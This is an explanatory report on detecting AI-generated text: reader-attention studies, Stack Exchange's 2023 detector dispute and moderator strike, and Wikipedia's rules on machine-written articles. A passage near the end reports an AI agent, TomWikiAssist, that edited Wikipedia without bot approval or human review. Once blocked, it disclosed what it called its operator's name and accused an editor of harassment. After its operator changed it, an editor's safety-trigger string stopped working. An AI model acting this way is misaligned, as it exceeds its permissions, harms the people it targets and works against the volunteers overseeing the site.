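The evidence on expertise is mixed. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers judged more accurately, which agrees with the Purdue result. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, the advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the beginners fixed 17%. Skill may matter more for finding a defect in working code than for judging a single line.

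Outside the laboratory, many programmers do not read AI-generated code closely. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they read every line before running it, and nearly all respondents had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), Hutchison, Patel and colleagues planted wrong suggestions in a code-completion tool that 55 students were using. Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single keypress also accepted more of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the wrong ones.

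### What fewer errors do to attention

As models improve, readers come across fewer mistakes and may stop looking for them. None of these studies varied the error rate of technical answers and measured how many errors readers caught, but several measured something close. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people a diagram-drawing tool that failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. The fewer failures people saw, the more they would pay to use it. That is a sensible response to a better tool, but it does not show that they checked its work less.

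A good record may matter less when people never learn whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each question, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better. Programmers get feedback at once when their code crashes, but may wait months for it when a defect is hidden.

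Two other results suggest that attention does fade. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one test where a tenth of the items were targets, they missed more than half of the targets. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

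Even if readers became much less attentive, they would not necessarily be worse off than in 2023. Based on the Purdue figures, about a fifth of ChatGPT's answers would contain an error that a reader missed. If only 10% of answers contained errors, no more than 10% could mislead readers, even if they stopped checking altogether.

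## Stack Exchange tests AI detectors and its moderators strike

Stack Overflow's ban on machine-written answers only worked if moderators could recognise them. In May 2023 Stack Exchange, the company behind the site, decided that neither detectors nor moderators could do this reliably, and told moderators across its network to stop suspending people for using ChatGPT. Many moderators agreed that detectors were poor but thought they could reliably recognise the answers themselves, and a week later they went on strike.

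### Running detectors on old posts

The company tested detectors on Stack Exchange posts from before ChatGPT's release. People had almost certainly written all of them, so the share that a detector flagged was its false positive rate. The results appear in private instructions that moderators received on 29 May, which the company released two months later as *(Historical) Policy on the use of GPT detectors* (2023). The detectors wrongly flagged 32% of the posts, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. When detectors had to agree, the rate fell to 12%, with a margin of 7 points. If moderators acted on a flag from either of two detectors, they would wrongly suspect about half of all human posts, which is consistent with the other two rates (32 + 32 − 12 = 52%).

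*GPT on the platform*, a June 2023 post by Philippe, the company's vice-president of community management, reported a larger test of one of the two detectors, which the AI company Hugging Face hosted. The test covered 500 answers of at least 400 characters each. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1, and the user sets the minimum score for flagging it.

| Score needed for a flag | Human answers wrongly flagged |
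|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18% (1 in 5.5) |
| 0.90 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.97 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.9975 | about 1 in 50 |

The company wanted a false positive rate below 1 in 50, which the detector reached only at the strictest of these settings. Even that result is uncertain, since 1 in 50 of 500 answers is only ten. The test also could not measure how many machine-written answers the detector would catch, because the sample contained none. Philippe warned that a very high threshold might leave a detector that hardly ever flagged anything. Another member, kaya3, replied that this was no reason to forbid it, since rapid Covid tests also missed many infections but people still found a positive result useful.

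### How many flags would be wrong

Even a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 50 can have low precision if few answers are machine-written. Philippe estimated that machine-written answers made up about 2.5% of Stack Overflow's answers in early 2023, or roughly 700 a week. By June the estimate was 70 to 100 a week, or about 0.3% if the total number of answers had stayed the same.

The table below applies these rates to 10,000 answers, on the assumption that the detector catches 90% of the machine-written ones, a figure that neither test measured. At a base rate of 2.5%, for example, the detector catches 225 of the 250 machine-written answers. With an 18% false positive rate, it also flags 1,755 of the 9,750 human answers.

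| Share machine-written | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 18% | 225 | 1,755 | 11% |
| 2.5% | 2% | 225 | 195 | 54% |
| 0.3% | 2% | 27 | 199 | 12% |

Even a detector that met the company's requirement would have been wrong almost half the time in early 2023, and nearly nine times out of ten by June, if someone had run it on every answer.

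In its private instructions, the company confused the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. It estimated that at least one of two detectors would flag about 50% of human posts, then restated this as "50% of posts detected as positive" being wrong. Every flag in its sample was wrong, because the sample contained only human posts. On the live site, if 2.5% of posts were machine-written and the detectors caught 90% of them, a 50% false positive rate would make about 96% of flags wrong. The mistake therefore made the detectors look better than they would have been as a screen for every new post.

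Philippe's post has a similar problem. He introduces 1 in 50 as a limit on the false positive rate, but then treats it as the share of suspensions that are wrong when he says that Stack Overflow would still have had about 150 wrongful suspensions in six months at this rate. That implies about 7,500 suspensions in total. A detector with a 2% false positive rate, run on the roughly 28,000 answers the site received each week in early 2023, would have wrongly flagged about 550 every week.

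But nobody was proposing to use a detector that way. If moderators ran one only on answers that already looked suspicious, and half of those were machine-written, 83% of its flags would be right even with an 18% false positive rate. That figure is probably too high, since human answers that sound like ChatGPT to a moderator may also be more likely than most to trigger a false positive.

### Detectors and second-language writers

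The company also objected that detectors were unfair to people who write English as a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had recently shown this in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

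The likely reason is perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word of a text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people with a small English vocabulary, who use common words in common combinations. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

Essays from a Chinese education forum differ from American school essays in more than the writer's first language, so comparing them cannot prove that vocabulary caused the detectors' errors. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT change the vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after it rewrote them with richer words, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. Rewriting also made the detectors easy to evade. After ChatGPT revised its own college admission essays into more literary language, the best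 detection rate fell from 100% to 13%, so people who wrote plainly and honestly were at more risk of being flagged than people who asked a chatbot for a second draft.

Stack Exchange does not record its members' first languages, so it compared countries. Members in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for ChatGPT use as their level of participation would predict. The ratio was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. The company concluded that moderators had unknowingly taken on the detectors' bias.

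But members in some countries may simply have posted more ChatGPT answers, as several people pointed out when the company released the instructions. In Stack Overflow's own 2023 survey of developers, 83.6% of respondents from India said they used AI tools or planned to, the highest share reported for any country. Using these tools doesn't necessarily mean posting their output on the site, but the survey casts doubt on the assumption that members everywhere did so equally. To tell whether the suspensions reflected bias or heavier use, someone would have to find out how many of the suspended members in each country had really used ChatGPT. Makyen, who helped negotiate for the moderators during the strike, noted that only the company could link large numbers of accounts to places.

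The evidence that detectors were biased is therefore much stronger than the evidence that suspensions were biased. Still, the company plausibly explained how the bias could affect even moderators who no longer used detectors. It said members had learned what ChatGPT "sounds like" partly from posts that detectors had flagged.

### The self-admission rule

The instructions of 29 May restricted much more than the use of detectors. Moderators could treat a post as machine-written only if its author freely admitted it, and they were not to ask for an admission or trick anyone into one. Obvious leftovers from pasting, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission, but writing style and answering speed did not. Moderators had to ignore or decline reports that relied on a detector or on intuition.

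Moderators could still suspend someone who repeatedly posted poor answers, as long as they gave poor quality as the reason. In principle, this let them judge the answers without guessing who wrote them. But on Stack Overflow it would have brought back the slow expert reading that the ban was supposed to avoid.

The next day the company published a shorter version. IT Brew reported that it asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone. But it left out the self-admission rule, and moderators could not reveal what the private version contained. The company also said publicly that moderators might have been biased against particular countries. Jon Ericson, a former community manager at the company, argued in *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023) that any evidence of bias should have gone to the moderators in private.

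### Moderators stop work

The strike began on 5 June with an open letter. More than a hundred of the network's roughly 540 moderators eventually signed it, as did many ordinary members. Moderators stopped handling reported posts, and volunteers switched off SmokeDetector, a program they had built to catch spam. Reports and spam soon piled up, especially on the larger sites, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025).

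On Academia, a site where people ask for advice about university careers, the strikers wrzlprmft, cag51 and Krause acknowledged that there would be false positives and false negatives, and said they were willing to take guidance. They demanded only that network rules let them delete most machine-written posts and warn or suspend the people who posted them. They argued that doing nothing was worse than making some mistakes, because bad advice on their site could damage someone's career. The company had imposed the same rule on Academia and Stack Overflow, although Academia had received only a handful of machine-written posts and Stack Overflow had received thousands.

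Wu and colleagues also trace the strike to older grievances. In 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator without warning, and others resigned in protest. One former moderator told the researchers that there would probably have been no strike if the AI problem had arrived in 2015. In June 2023 the company also stopped publishing its regular free copy of the network's content, which gave the strikers another complaint. The study draws on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews. It may reflect the strikers' views more than those of members who kept working, because the researchers recruited partly through a chat server that moderators created during the strike.

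### Suspensions and unfinished drafts

Two days into the strike, Philippe published the company's case against the moderators' judgement. He focused on members who posted at least three answers in a week, because they had once written about half of Stack Overflow's answers. The share of these frequent answerers whom moderators suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4% to 6.6% after the site began suspending people for using ChatGPT.

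Philippe calculated that if the extra suspensions were correct, the site should have been receiving at least 330 machine-written answers a week, based on 110 people posting three each. The company compared this with an estimate that did not depend on moderators. Stack Exchange automatically saves a draft a few seconds after someone stops typing, so a person who composes an answer on the site usually leaves several drafts, while a person who pastes one leaves few. Many people write their answers in another program, so the number of drafts cannot show whether a particular answer was machine-written, but a rise in the proportion of answers with few drafts can indicate roughly how many people are pasting from ChatGPT. By June this method gave an estimate of fewer than 100 machine-written answers a week, and Philippe inferred that many of the suspended people had not used ChatGPT.

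The draft estimate is right only if people who pasted answers in June behaved like those who pasted them in December. The company had checked the method against other measures only near the peak of the surge. kaya3 and starball, another member, suggested that people who knew about the ban would paste an answer and then edit it on the site to disguise it. The edits would produce extra drafts and make the answer look human-written under the company's method.

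The figure of 330 also depends on each suspended person having posted at least three machine-written answers in the week, but some may have posted fewer and written the rest themselves. If each had posted only one, the minimum would be 110 a week, barely above the company's estimate. The calculation also counts every suspension as one for ChatGPT use, but this matters less because the earlier suspension rate for other offences was so low.

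Philippe argued that accurate suspensions could have continued at this rate only if ordinary members kept taking up ChatGPT. But new people could have kept joining, as kaya3 pointed out, and others could have returned from a week's suspension and used ChatGPT again. The 6.6% rate alone is little help in estimating how many suspensions were wrong. For that, the company would have needed to know how many of the suspended people had used ChatGPT, and it acknowledged that it could not tell.

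The company also suspected that wrongful suspensions were driving good members away. The number of frequent answerers had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. Philippe argued that they had not run out of questions, because the number of questions per frequent answerer had risen to about 18 a week. kaya3 gave an example to show that this number can rise even when people leave because there are fewer questions to answer. In the example, a site gets 100 questions a day, of which 50 people answer one each and ten people answer five each. Questions then fall to 60 a day, and 15 of the occasional answerers and five of the heavy ones leave. The remaining 35 occasional and five heavy answerers can still answer every question, but the number of questions per heavy answerer has risen from ten to twelve.

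Starball's figures support this explanation. After ChatGPT's release, the number of frequent answerers fell about four times as fast as before, and the number of frequent askers fell about five times as fast. Answers per question stayed close to 0.74 across the network. Moderators' suspensions for posting ChatGPT answers are unlikely to have made people stop asking questions, while ChatGPT itself is an obvious reason to stop. Some good answerers may still have left after a false accusation, but the overall decline doesn't show how many.

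Philippe's most direct evidence came from appeals. Staff often could not verify that an appellant had used ChatGPT, although they could nearly always confirm moderators' decisions about other offences. But the later negotiations revealed internal guidance that staff should almost never contact moderators about their decisions, so a moderator might have had good evidence that staff never asked to see.

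The moderators also said that the company had tested the wrong thing, because they did not rely on detectors. One Stack Overflow moderator wrote that the tools had been plainly unreliable since about the second week of the surge. In the comments collected in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), a member who reported many suspicious posts described noticing something odd in one answer and then checking the author's earlier ones. This can reveal a sudden change from short, careless notes to polished essays, which a detector run on a single post cannot pick up.

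Philippe conceded that the share of wrongful suspensions might be small, but he thought this unlikely. The data warranted an investigation, but they were too indirect to justify a rule that excluded nearly all of the moderators' evidence, including kinds that nobody had tested.

### One strong sign or several weak ones

Three representatives of the company and three elected by the strikers negotiated for several weeks and announced an agreement on 2 August. DevClass reported that moderators could again remove a post for being machine-written if they found one strong indicator or several weaker ones. A strong indicator almost never appears in human writing, while a weak one often points to a machine but sometimes appears in human posts too.

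Combining weak signs can work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sign appears in 50% of machine-written answers and 10% of human ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the answer by five. If three such signs are unrelated, finding all of them multiplies the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. At a base rate of 2.5%, the odds rise from 1 to 39 to about 3 to 1, so about 76% of answers with all three signs would be machine-written. At a base rate of 0.3%, only about 27% would be.

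A strong sign, one that appeared in 20% of machine-written answers but only one human answer in 10,000, would do better. It would multiply the odds that an answer was machine-written by 2,000. About 98% of the answers containing it would be machine-written at the higher base rate, and 86% at the lower one. But 80% of machine-written answers would not contain it.

This supports the moderators' claim that combining signs leads to fewer errors, but only if the signs are at least partly independent. Long sentences, faultless grammar and a formal tone often occur together in careful human writing, so counting them as three separate signs would exaggerate the evidence. A better third sign would be based on something other than style, such as a long answer that appeared a minute after the question.

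Under the agreement, staff must approve every heuristic, and moderators must be able to tell staff, if asked, which ones led to a decision. Moderators start with a warning and move to longer suspensions if the person continues. The company also agreed to warn people about the ban when they paste text into an answer, because many people whom moderators had warned or suspended hadn't known about it.

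Other terms dealt with how the company had made the rule. It can no longer order moderators to act against members unless a public policy supports the action, and moderators get at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy. In *Reshaping platform governmentality*, Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026) interpret the strike as a struggle over autonomy as well as AI, in which moderators used the platform's own features to organise against its owner. The organisers called off the strike on 7 August. In the Stack Exchange post that introduced the new rules, Philippe apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism.

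### Keeping the signs secret

The published rules have blanks in place of the lists of heuristics. Stack Exchange had been willing to publish the lists, but the moderators voted to keep them secret, even though the strike had been partly about private instructions. Moderators, staff and some experienced volunteers can see the lists.

The main reason for secrecy is that people who paste machine-written answers could remove the signs if they knew them. Stack Exchange keeps its exact tests for vote fraud private for the same reason. Members who report suspicious posts do not need the list, since a moderator makes the decision. One member wanted the obvious signs published, such as an opening statement that a large language model wrote the answer, but another replied that this would tell nobody anything new.

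However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Someone whose answer was removed may not know which features counted against it, and so cannot easily explain them. Outside researchers cannot test how often each sign appears in human posts, or whether it appears more often in those by second-language writers. Such testing matters because the best evidence of bias in detectors came from researchers who could run them on essays they chose.

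Staff review fills part of the gap. Users can appeal a decision to the company, and staff can now ask the moderator for reasons. But this mainly catches errors when people appeal, and a newcomer who has lost a single answer may just leave. The company could reduce the problem without revealing the list of heuristics. It could regularly publish the number of removals, appeals and reversals, along with each heuristic's error rate on posts from before ChatGPT, without naming the heuristics.

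### How well moderators recognise machine-written answers

The agreement also required a test of the moderators. The company began one in September 2023, using screenshots of human answers from Stack Overflow and of answers it had generated with GPT-4. Participants could not see the question, the author's other posts or the time of posting. Moderators complained that this removed much of the evidence they normally used. They also said that people rarely posted answers from GPT-4, because it required a paid subscription at the time.

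*Moderator run AI detection accuracy experiment results* describes a more realistic test designed by two participants in the dispute, known as wizzwizz4 and Mithical. They set up an imitation question-and-answer site with posts from Stack Exchange sites that had closed before 2019, and added answers from ChatGPT, Bing and Google's chatbot. They based the fake users' behaviour on about a hundred real posts whose authors had admitted using AI. The people taking the test could look at each author's history and the timing of the posts, and they judged up to 40 answers each.

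Between November 2023 and January 2024, 33 people took part, including 11 current moderators. They scored 92% on human answers and 74% on machine-written ones, on a scale that gave partial credit for partly right judgements. Moderators did no better than other members. Most errors were mistaking machine-written answers for human ones, which suggests that participants were cautious about making accusations.

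Moderators would presumably act only when they felt sure, so one reader reanalysed the results using only confident judgements. Moderators confidently accused about 2% of human answers and caught about a third of the machine-written ones. In the test, where nearly half of the answers were machine-written, 69 of their 74 confident accusations (93%) were right. If moderators judged every answer just as accurately on a site where 2.5% were machine-written, only about 28% of their accusations would be right. In practice they mostly look at posts that someone has already reported, so the real figure is probably between 28% and 93%. A second opinion would also help, since only one human answer drew confident accusations from more than one moderator.

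The volunteers ran the test without professional help, and they caution against drawing firm conclusions from it. Participants chose to take part, saw the answers in the same order and may have been influenced by the random scores shown beside each answer. Too few people gave details of their background for the organisers to examine bias against second-language writers. Stack Overflow's ban also covers answers that a person wrote and a chatbot reworded, but the test included only one. Participants judged that answer 32 times, calling it simply human 19 times and identifying it correctly eight times.

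Both sides posted their results in November 2024. A commenter who had read them complained that they seemed to point in opposite directions, but they measured different things. The company tested whether people could recognise a better model's writing from the text alone, while the volunteers tested whether they could recognise writing from the usual models of 2023 with all the evidence available on the site. Models more capable than GPT-4 are now free to use, so the company's choice of model looks less unrealistic than it did, but its decision to hide the context is still hard to justify.

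The agreement made the bans enforceable again. By the end of August 2023, cag51 had told Academia's members that the strike had succeeded, and a moderator of Super User, the network's site for computer enthusiasts, said moderation was largely back to how it was before May. Neither the company nor the moderators appear to have published an error rate for the removals made since then. The hundred or so admitted cases behind the volunteers' test show that moderators often caught the right people, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because they leave out people who were wrongly accused.

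## Wikipedia's rules on machine-written articles

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of its release. English Wikipedia's editors, also volunteers, took more than three years to adopt a comparable rule. Some had tried the tool straight away. On 6 December 2022, an editor named Richard Knipel used ChatGPT to draft an article called "Artwork title". When editors discussed a ban in 2023, the prevailing view was that it would be too harsh, because the tools helped some of them work faster. The verifiability policy already let anyone remove unsupported claims, but someone first had to check the sources to find out which claims were unsupported.

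### The cleanup project

In December 2023, editors chatting on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed that a number of odd articles shared a style. The articles used phrases such as "stands as a testament" and "rich cultural heritage", ended with a conclusion, and sometimes had a section on why the subject mattered. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in artificial intelligence in Rennes. Lebleu told 404 Media for *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that the editors found they could reproduce the style with ChatGPT, and they used its catchphrases to find more such articles.

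Lebleu and the others founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that looks for machine-written text and repairs or removes it. The group cannot make rules, but it has written a guide, which 林 (2026) describes in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. An editor starts with a suspicious sentence and checks whether the cited source supports it. If it doesn't, the editor looks at the article's first version and the same person's other recent additions. The guide recommends talking to that person before taking further steps. Editors can take cases they can't resolve alone to a public noticeboard.

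One of the project's examples is an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its machine-written passages cited real publications in German and French, but these were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A reader who checked only that the references existed would have found nothing wrong.

### Deletion without a discussion

Editors normally discuss an article for a week before deciding whether to delete it. By 2025 this was too slow to keep up with machine-written articles. One editor who reviews new submissions reported being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In August 2025 editors agreed that an administrator, a volunteer with the power to delete pages, could remove some of these articles immediately. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, editors reasoned that they needed to delete bogus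 articles as quickly as other people could generate them.

Only a few kinds of evidence count under the rule. One is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Another is references that make no sense, such as papers that do not exist or, in an example from Slashdot's summary of the 404 Media report, research on beetles in an article about computer science. 林 reports that by October 2026 the rule also covered odd technical markers that chatbots leave in a text. Editors must first rule out innocent explanations such as a typing error or a dead link, and one bad reference is not enough.

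The rule's official name is "LLM-generated pages without human review", and the evidence it accepts indicates a lack of review as much as machine authorship. Anyone who had read the article before posting it would have deleted the chatbot's greeting, and anyone who had looked up the references would have noticed that they did not exist. An administrator can therefore delete such an article without relying only on a guess about who wrote it, and without knowing anything about the subject.

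Requiring such strict evidence should keep mistaken deletions rare, but it also lets many machine-written articles through. If someone removes the greeting and the references look plausible, the article is safe from speedy deletion, even if it is entirely wrong. Editors must then use the week-long discussion while the article stays online. Lebleu called the rule a "band-aid" when it was new.

### Why broader rules kept failing

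Editors adopted their first general guideline on machine-written articles on 24 November 2025, after a discussion that began in October. In its two sentences, quoted by Willison (2025), they acknowledged that large language models can be useful but said people should not use them "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". The guideline did not forbid writing a two-line article by hand and having a chatbot expand it to two thousand words. Many editors considered it a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

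An attempt to replace it with something more substantial failed. In a statement quoted in Vucense's *Wikipedia bans AI*, Lebleu, an administrator under the name Chaotic Enby, later blamed such failures on proposals that tried to settle a large and complicated subject all at once. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) reports that most editors wanted a change but disagreed about which one, and found the drafts either too vague or too rigid. A Wikipedia guideline needs broad agreement, so a long proposal is at a disadvantage, because an editor who likes nine of its clauses may still oppose it over the tenth. Narrower rules on AI-generated images, drafts and discussion comments had passed more easily.

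Wikipedia has used automated programs since 2002, including some that use machine learning to recognise and undo vandalism, and a carelessly worded ban on machine-written articles could have covered them too. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (2026) says that both the editors and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, had avoided blanket rules partly for this reason.

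Although the proposal failed, the editor who summed up the discussion recorded a consensus for better guidelines in the same spirit. Over the following months, administrators received more and more reports about language models, and Lebleu told 404 Media that editors "were being overwhelmed". By then, people who had been cautiously optimistic about the technology were becoming worried.

### TomWikiAssist

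In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began creating and changing articles, mainly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. ForkLog reports that one of them was about scalable oversight. Editors who review every new article recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. When one of them asked, the account replied that it was an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions by itself. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude. A post on the agent's blog, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI agent runs the I'm being censored playbook after getting banned*, says its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia but that it picked the articles and made the changes without human approval.

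An editor stopped the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and Lebleu blocked the account as an unapproved bot. A blocked account can usually still write on its own discussion page, and a few days later the agent answered a question there and gave what it said was its operator's full name. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the program. The agent then posted a complaint accusing the editor of harassment, and editors blocked it from that page too.

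The agent had already broken two rules, the November guideline against generating new articles and the much older requirement that people get approval before running a bot. But the incident showed that the existing rules fitted such agents poorly. The bot rules were mostly about programs that edit very fast or make a great many edits, whereas TomWikiAssist worked at about the pace of a person. The November guideline did not cover the agent's changes to existing articles. It was also unclear whom editors should hold responsible, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a contributor's real name and nobody knew whether the name the agent had given was correct. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which disguised its internet address and ignored warnings.

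The new guideline passed the next day. Lebleu told Adair that it covered agents as well as people because an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a person with a chatbot. It is unclear how many votes the incident changed. Editors had been debating agents since mid-February in a thread that drew over 140 comments, and Lebleu's explanation to 404 Media gave more weight to the growing number of ordinary reports. TomWikiAssist also did little harm to the encyclopedia. It was easy to deal with because editors could recognize it from its prose and it then confirmed that it was an agent. One editor in the thread bet that anyone there could run an agent on Wikipedia without being caught.

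### The guideline of 20 March 2026

The new guideline prohibits using a language model "to generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that such text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, including verifiability. It passed by 44 votes to 2, although some reports give 40 to 2.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes two exceptions to the ban. One lets editors ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing and use some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that a model can change the meaning of a text so that the cited source no longer supports it. Suppose a source says that a mill closed after the flood of 1911. An editor writes "The mill closed after the flood of 1911", and the model suggests the smoother "The flood of 1911 forced the mill to close". The source doesn't say that the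 flood caused the closure.

The other exception lets editors use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate instructions. Before the new guideline, an organisation called OKA had paid editors in poorer countries a stipend of a little under $400 and encouraged them to translate articles with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. Other editors then found translations that clearly nobody had reviewed, according to Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*, and set stricter standards for OKA's editors. Still allowing translation makes some sense, because a translator can compare the result with a finished article, whereas a person who asks for a new article may have nothing to compare it with.

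Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. German editors had voted on machine-written text a month earlier, and Lebleu credited them and Stack Overflow with paving the way. The German vote was much closer, at 208 to 108, or about 66% in favour compared with 96% in the English vote, but nearly seven times as many people took part. The English result therefore shows that hardly anyone in the discussion objected to this wording, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands of editors who stayed away. The Chinese edition was further behind. 林 found that its page for an AI cleanup project, which dates from 29 September 2026, was still a placeholder a month later.

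### How editors recognise machine-written text

Wikipedia's editors publish their list of signs that a text is machine-written, while Stack Exchange's moderators keep theirs secret. The cleanup project's page "Signs of AI writing" lists patterns its members have seen in "many thousands of instances" of machine-written text on the site (quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia*, 2025). They include heavy use of em dashes and of the word "moreover", curly quotation marks where most editors type straight ones, and promotional words like "breathtaking". The list is only advice, so using an em dash does not break a rule.

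Publishing the list of signs lets people remove them before they post, which is the drawback Stack Exchange's moderators feared. But it also means that any editor can apply the list, a person under suspicion can see what looked wrong and explain it, and outsiders can check how often the signs appear in articles from before 2022.

In 2023 and early 2024, editors could find ChatGPT's articles by searching for its stock phrases. By 2025 they relied more on structure, Le Fil IA reports. They looked for habits such as grouping things in threes and negative parallelism, which denies one thing in order to assert a grander one, as in "The bridge is not just a crossing but a symbol of the town." Newer models may have dropped the old phrases, or people may have learned to delete them. The change made the editors' job harder, because politicians, advertisers and students use these structures too. A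 single example proves nothing, so editors look for several in the same text.

Editors also look at users' behaviour. A user who posts five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes will seem suspicious, because nobody can type that fast. But the user might have written the articles over a few months and then posted them together, so the speed shows only that the text was pasted in. Editors still have to work out where it came from.

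Since September 2026, a tool called LLM Paste Check has automatically checked for such evidence in text that people paste into Wikipedia's visual editor. If a long enough passage carries hidden information showing that it came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek, the tool shows a warning with an option to remove the text. Anyone who keeps it must give a reason. People can probably avoid the warning by pasting the text into a plain text editor first, so it will mostly reach those who did not know the rule.

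### How many new articles are machine-written

Brooks and colleagues (2024) made the first widely quoted estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles were machine-written. They tested about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 with two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, each set to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5% of the new articles. They flagged smaller shares of new articles in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles were often self-promotional or one-sided on a controversial subject.

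Brooks and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because detectors miss some machine-written text. But if 1% of human-written articles are wrongly flagged, they account for about one percentage point of the 5% flagged, and the minimum is nearer 4%. The reviewer for The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's own newspaper, had serious concerns about the numbers' reliability, but noted that they might reassure editors who had expected ChatGPT to overrun the site.

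Later figures are much higher than the 2024 estimate. Detection software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15 to 16% in early 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier one because they include drafts, and reviewers reject a lot of poor drafts before they become articles.

The fall has two possible explanations. People may have posted less machine-written text, perhaps because of the November guideline or a filter that editors introduced in December to catch it. Or they may have posted just as much, and the detector missed more of it because newer models write differently or because people disguised the text better. The figures can't settle this, as a little arithmetic shows. The share of pages that a detector flags is

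flagged share = b × (1 − FNR) + (1 − b) × FPR

where b is the base rate, as before. Suppose that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and at first catches 90% of machine-written ones. A flagged share of 20% then means that about 21% of pages were machine-written. If the detector stayed equally good, a later share of 15.5% means that the true figure fell to about 16%. But the true figure could also have stayed at 21% while the detector's catch rate dropped from 90% to 69%. Testing the detector on fresh text from current models would help to tell these apart, although it would not reveal how carefully people disguise what they post.

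The number of edits made by accounts that administrators had blocked for using language models was still rising in October 2025. An editor's graph in The Signpost (2025) showed it doubling about every 100 days, which would mean a twelvefold increase in a year. Part of that growth must reflect administrators' greater willingness to block people, and the count probably includes some edits that those people wrote themselves.

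### Why a suspicious style or a high score is not enough

If about a fifth of new pages are machine-written, a detector with the rates assumed above would correctly flag 189 of every 1,000 new pages and wrongly flag eight, a precision of about 96%. Yet even a very high detector score is not valid grounds for speedy deletion, and editors have good reasons for this besides the eight mistakes.

A detector cannot distinguish permitted uses of a model from forbidden ones. An editor may get a high score after using a model only to correct grammar, or to translate an article as the rules allow. The detector may also flag text that the editor didn't add. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame and has students edit Wikipedia, traced some flags on their work to machine-written text already in the articles, Wiki Education reports. The assumed rates may not hold either,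 because rewording, unusual formatting or a model that the detector was not trained on can change the score.

A detector score also gives the accused author no specific evidence to respond to. Anyone can see a leftover chatbot greeting or check whether a cited paper exists, and the author can explain the problem. But an author whose article scores 97% can only insist that the detector is wrong.

Stylistic signs have the same weakness. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* notes that the speedy deletion rule does not allow them to be the "sole basis" for removing a page. The March guideline protects editors in a similar way. It says that some editors may simply write like a language model, and that "more evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs is needed to justify sanctions". The guideline advises considering whether the text follows the content policies and what else the person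 has done recently.

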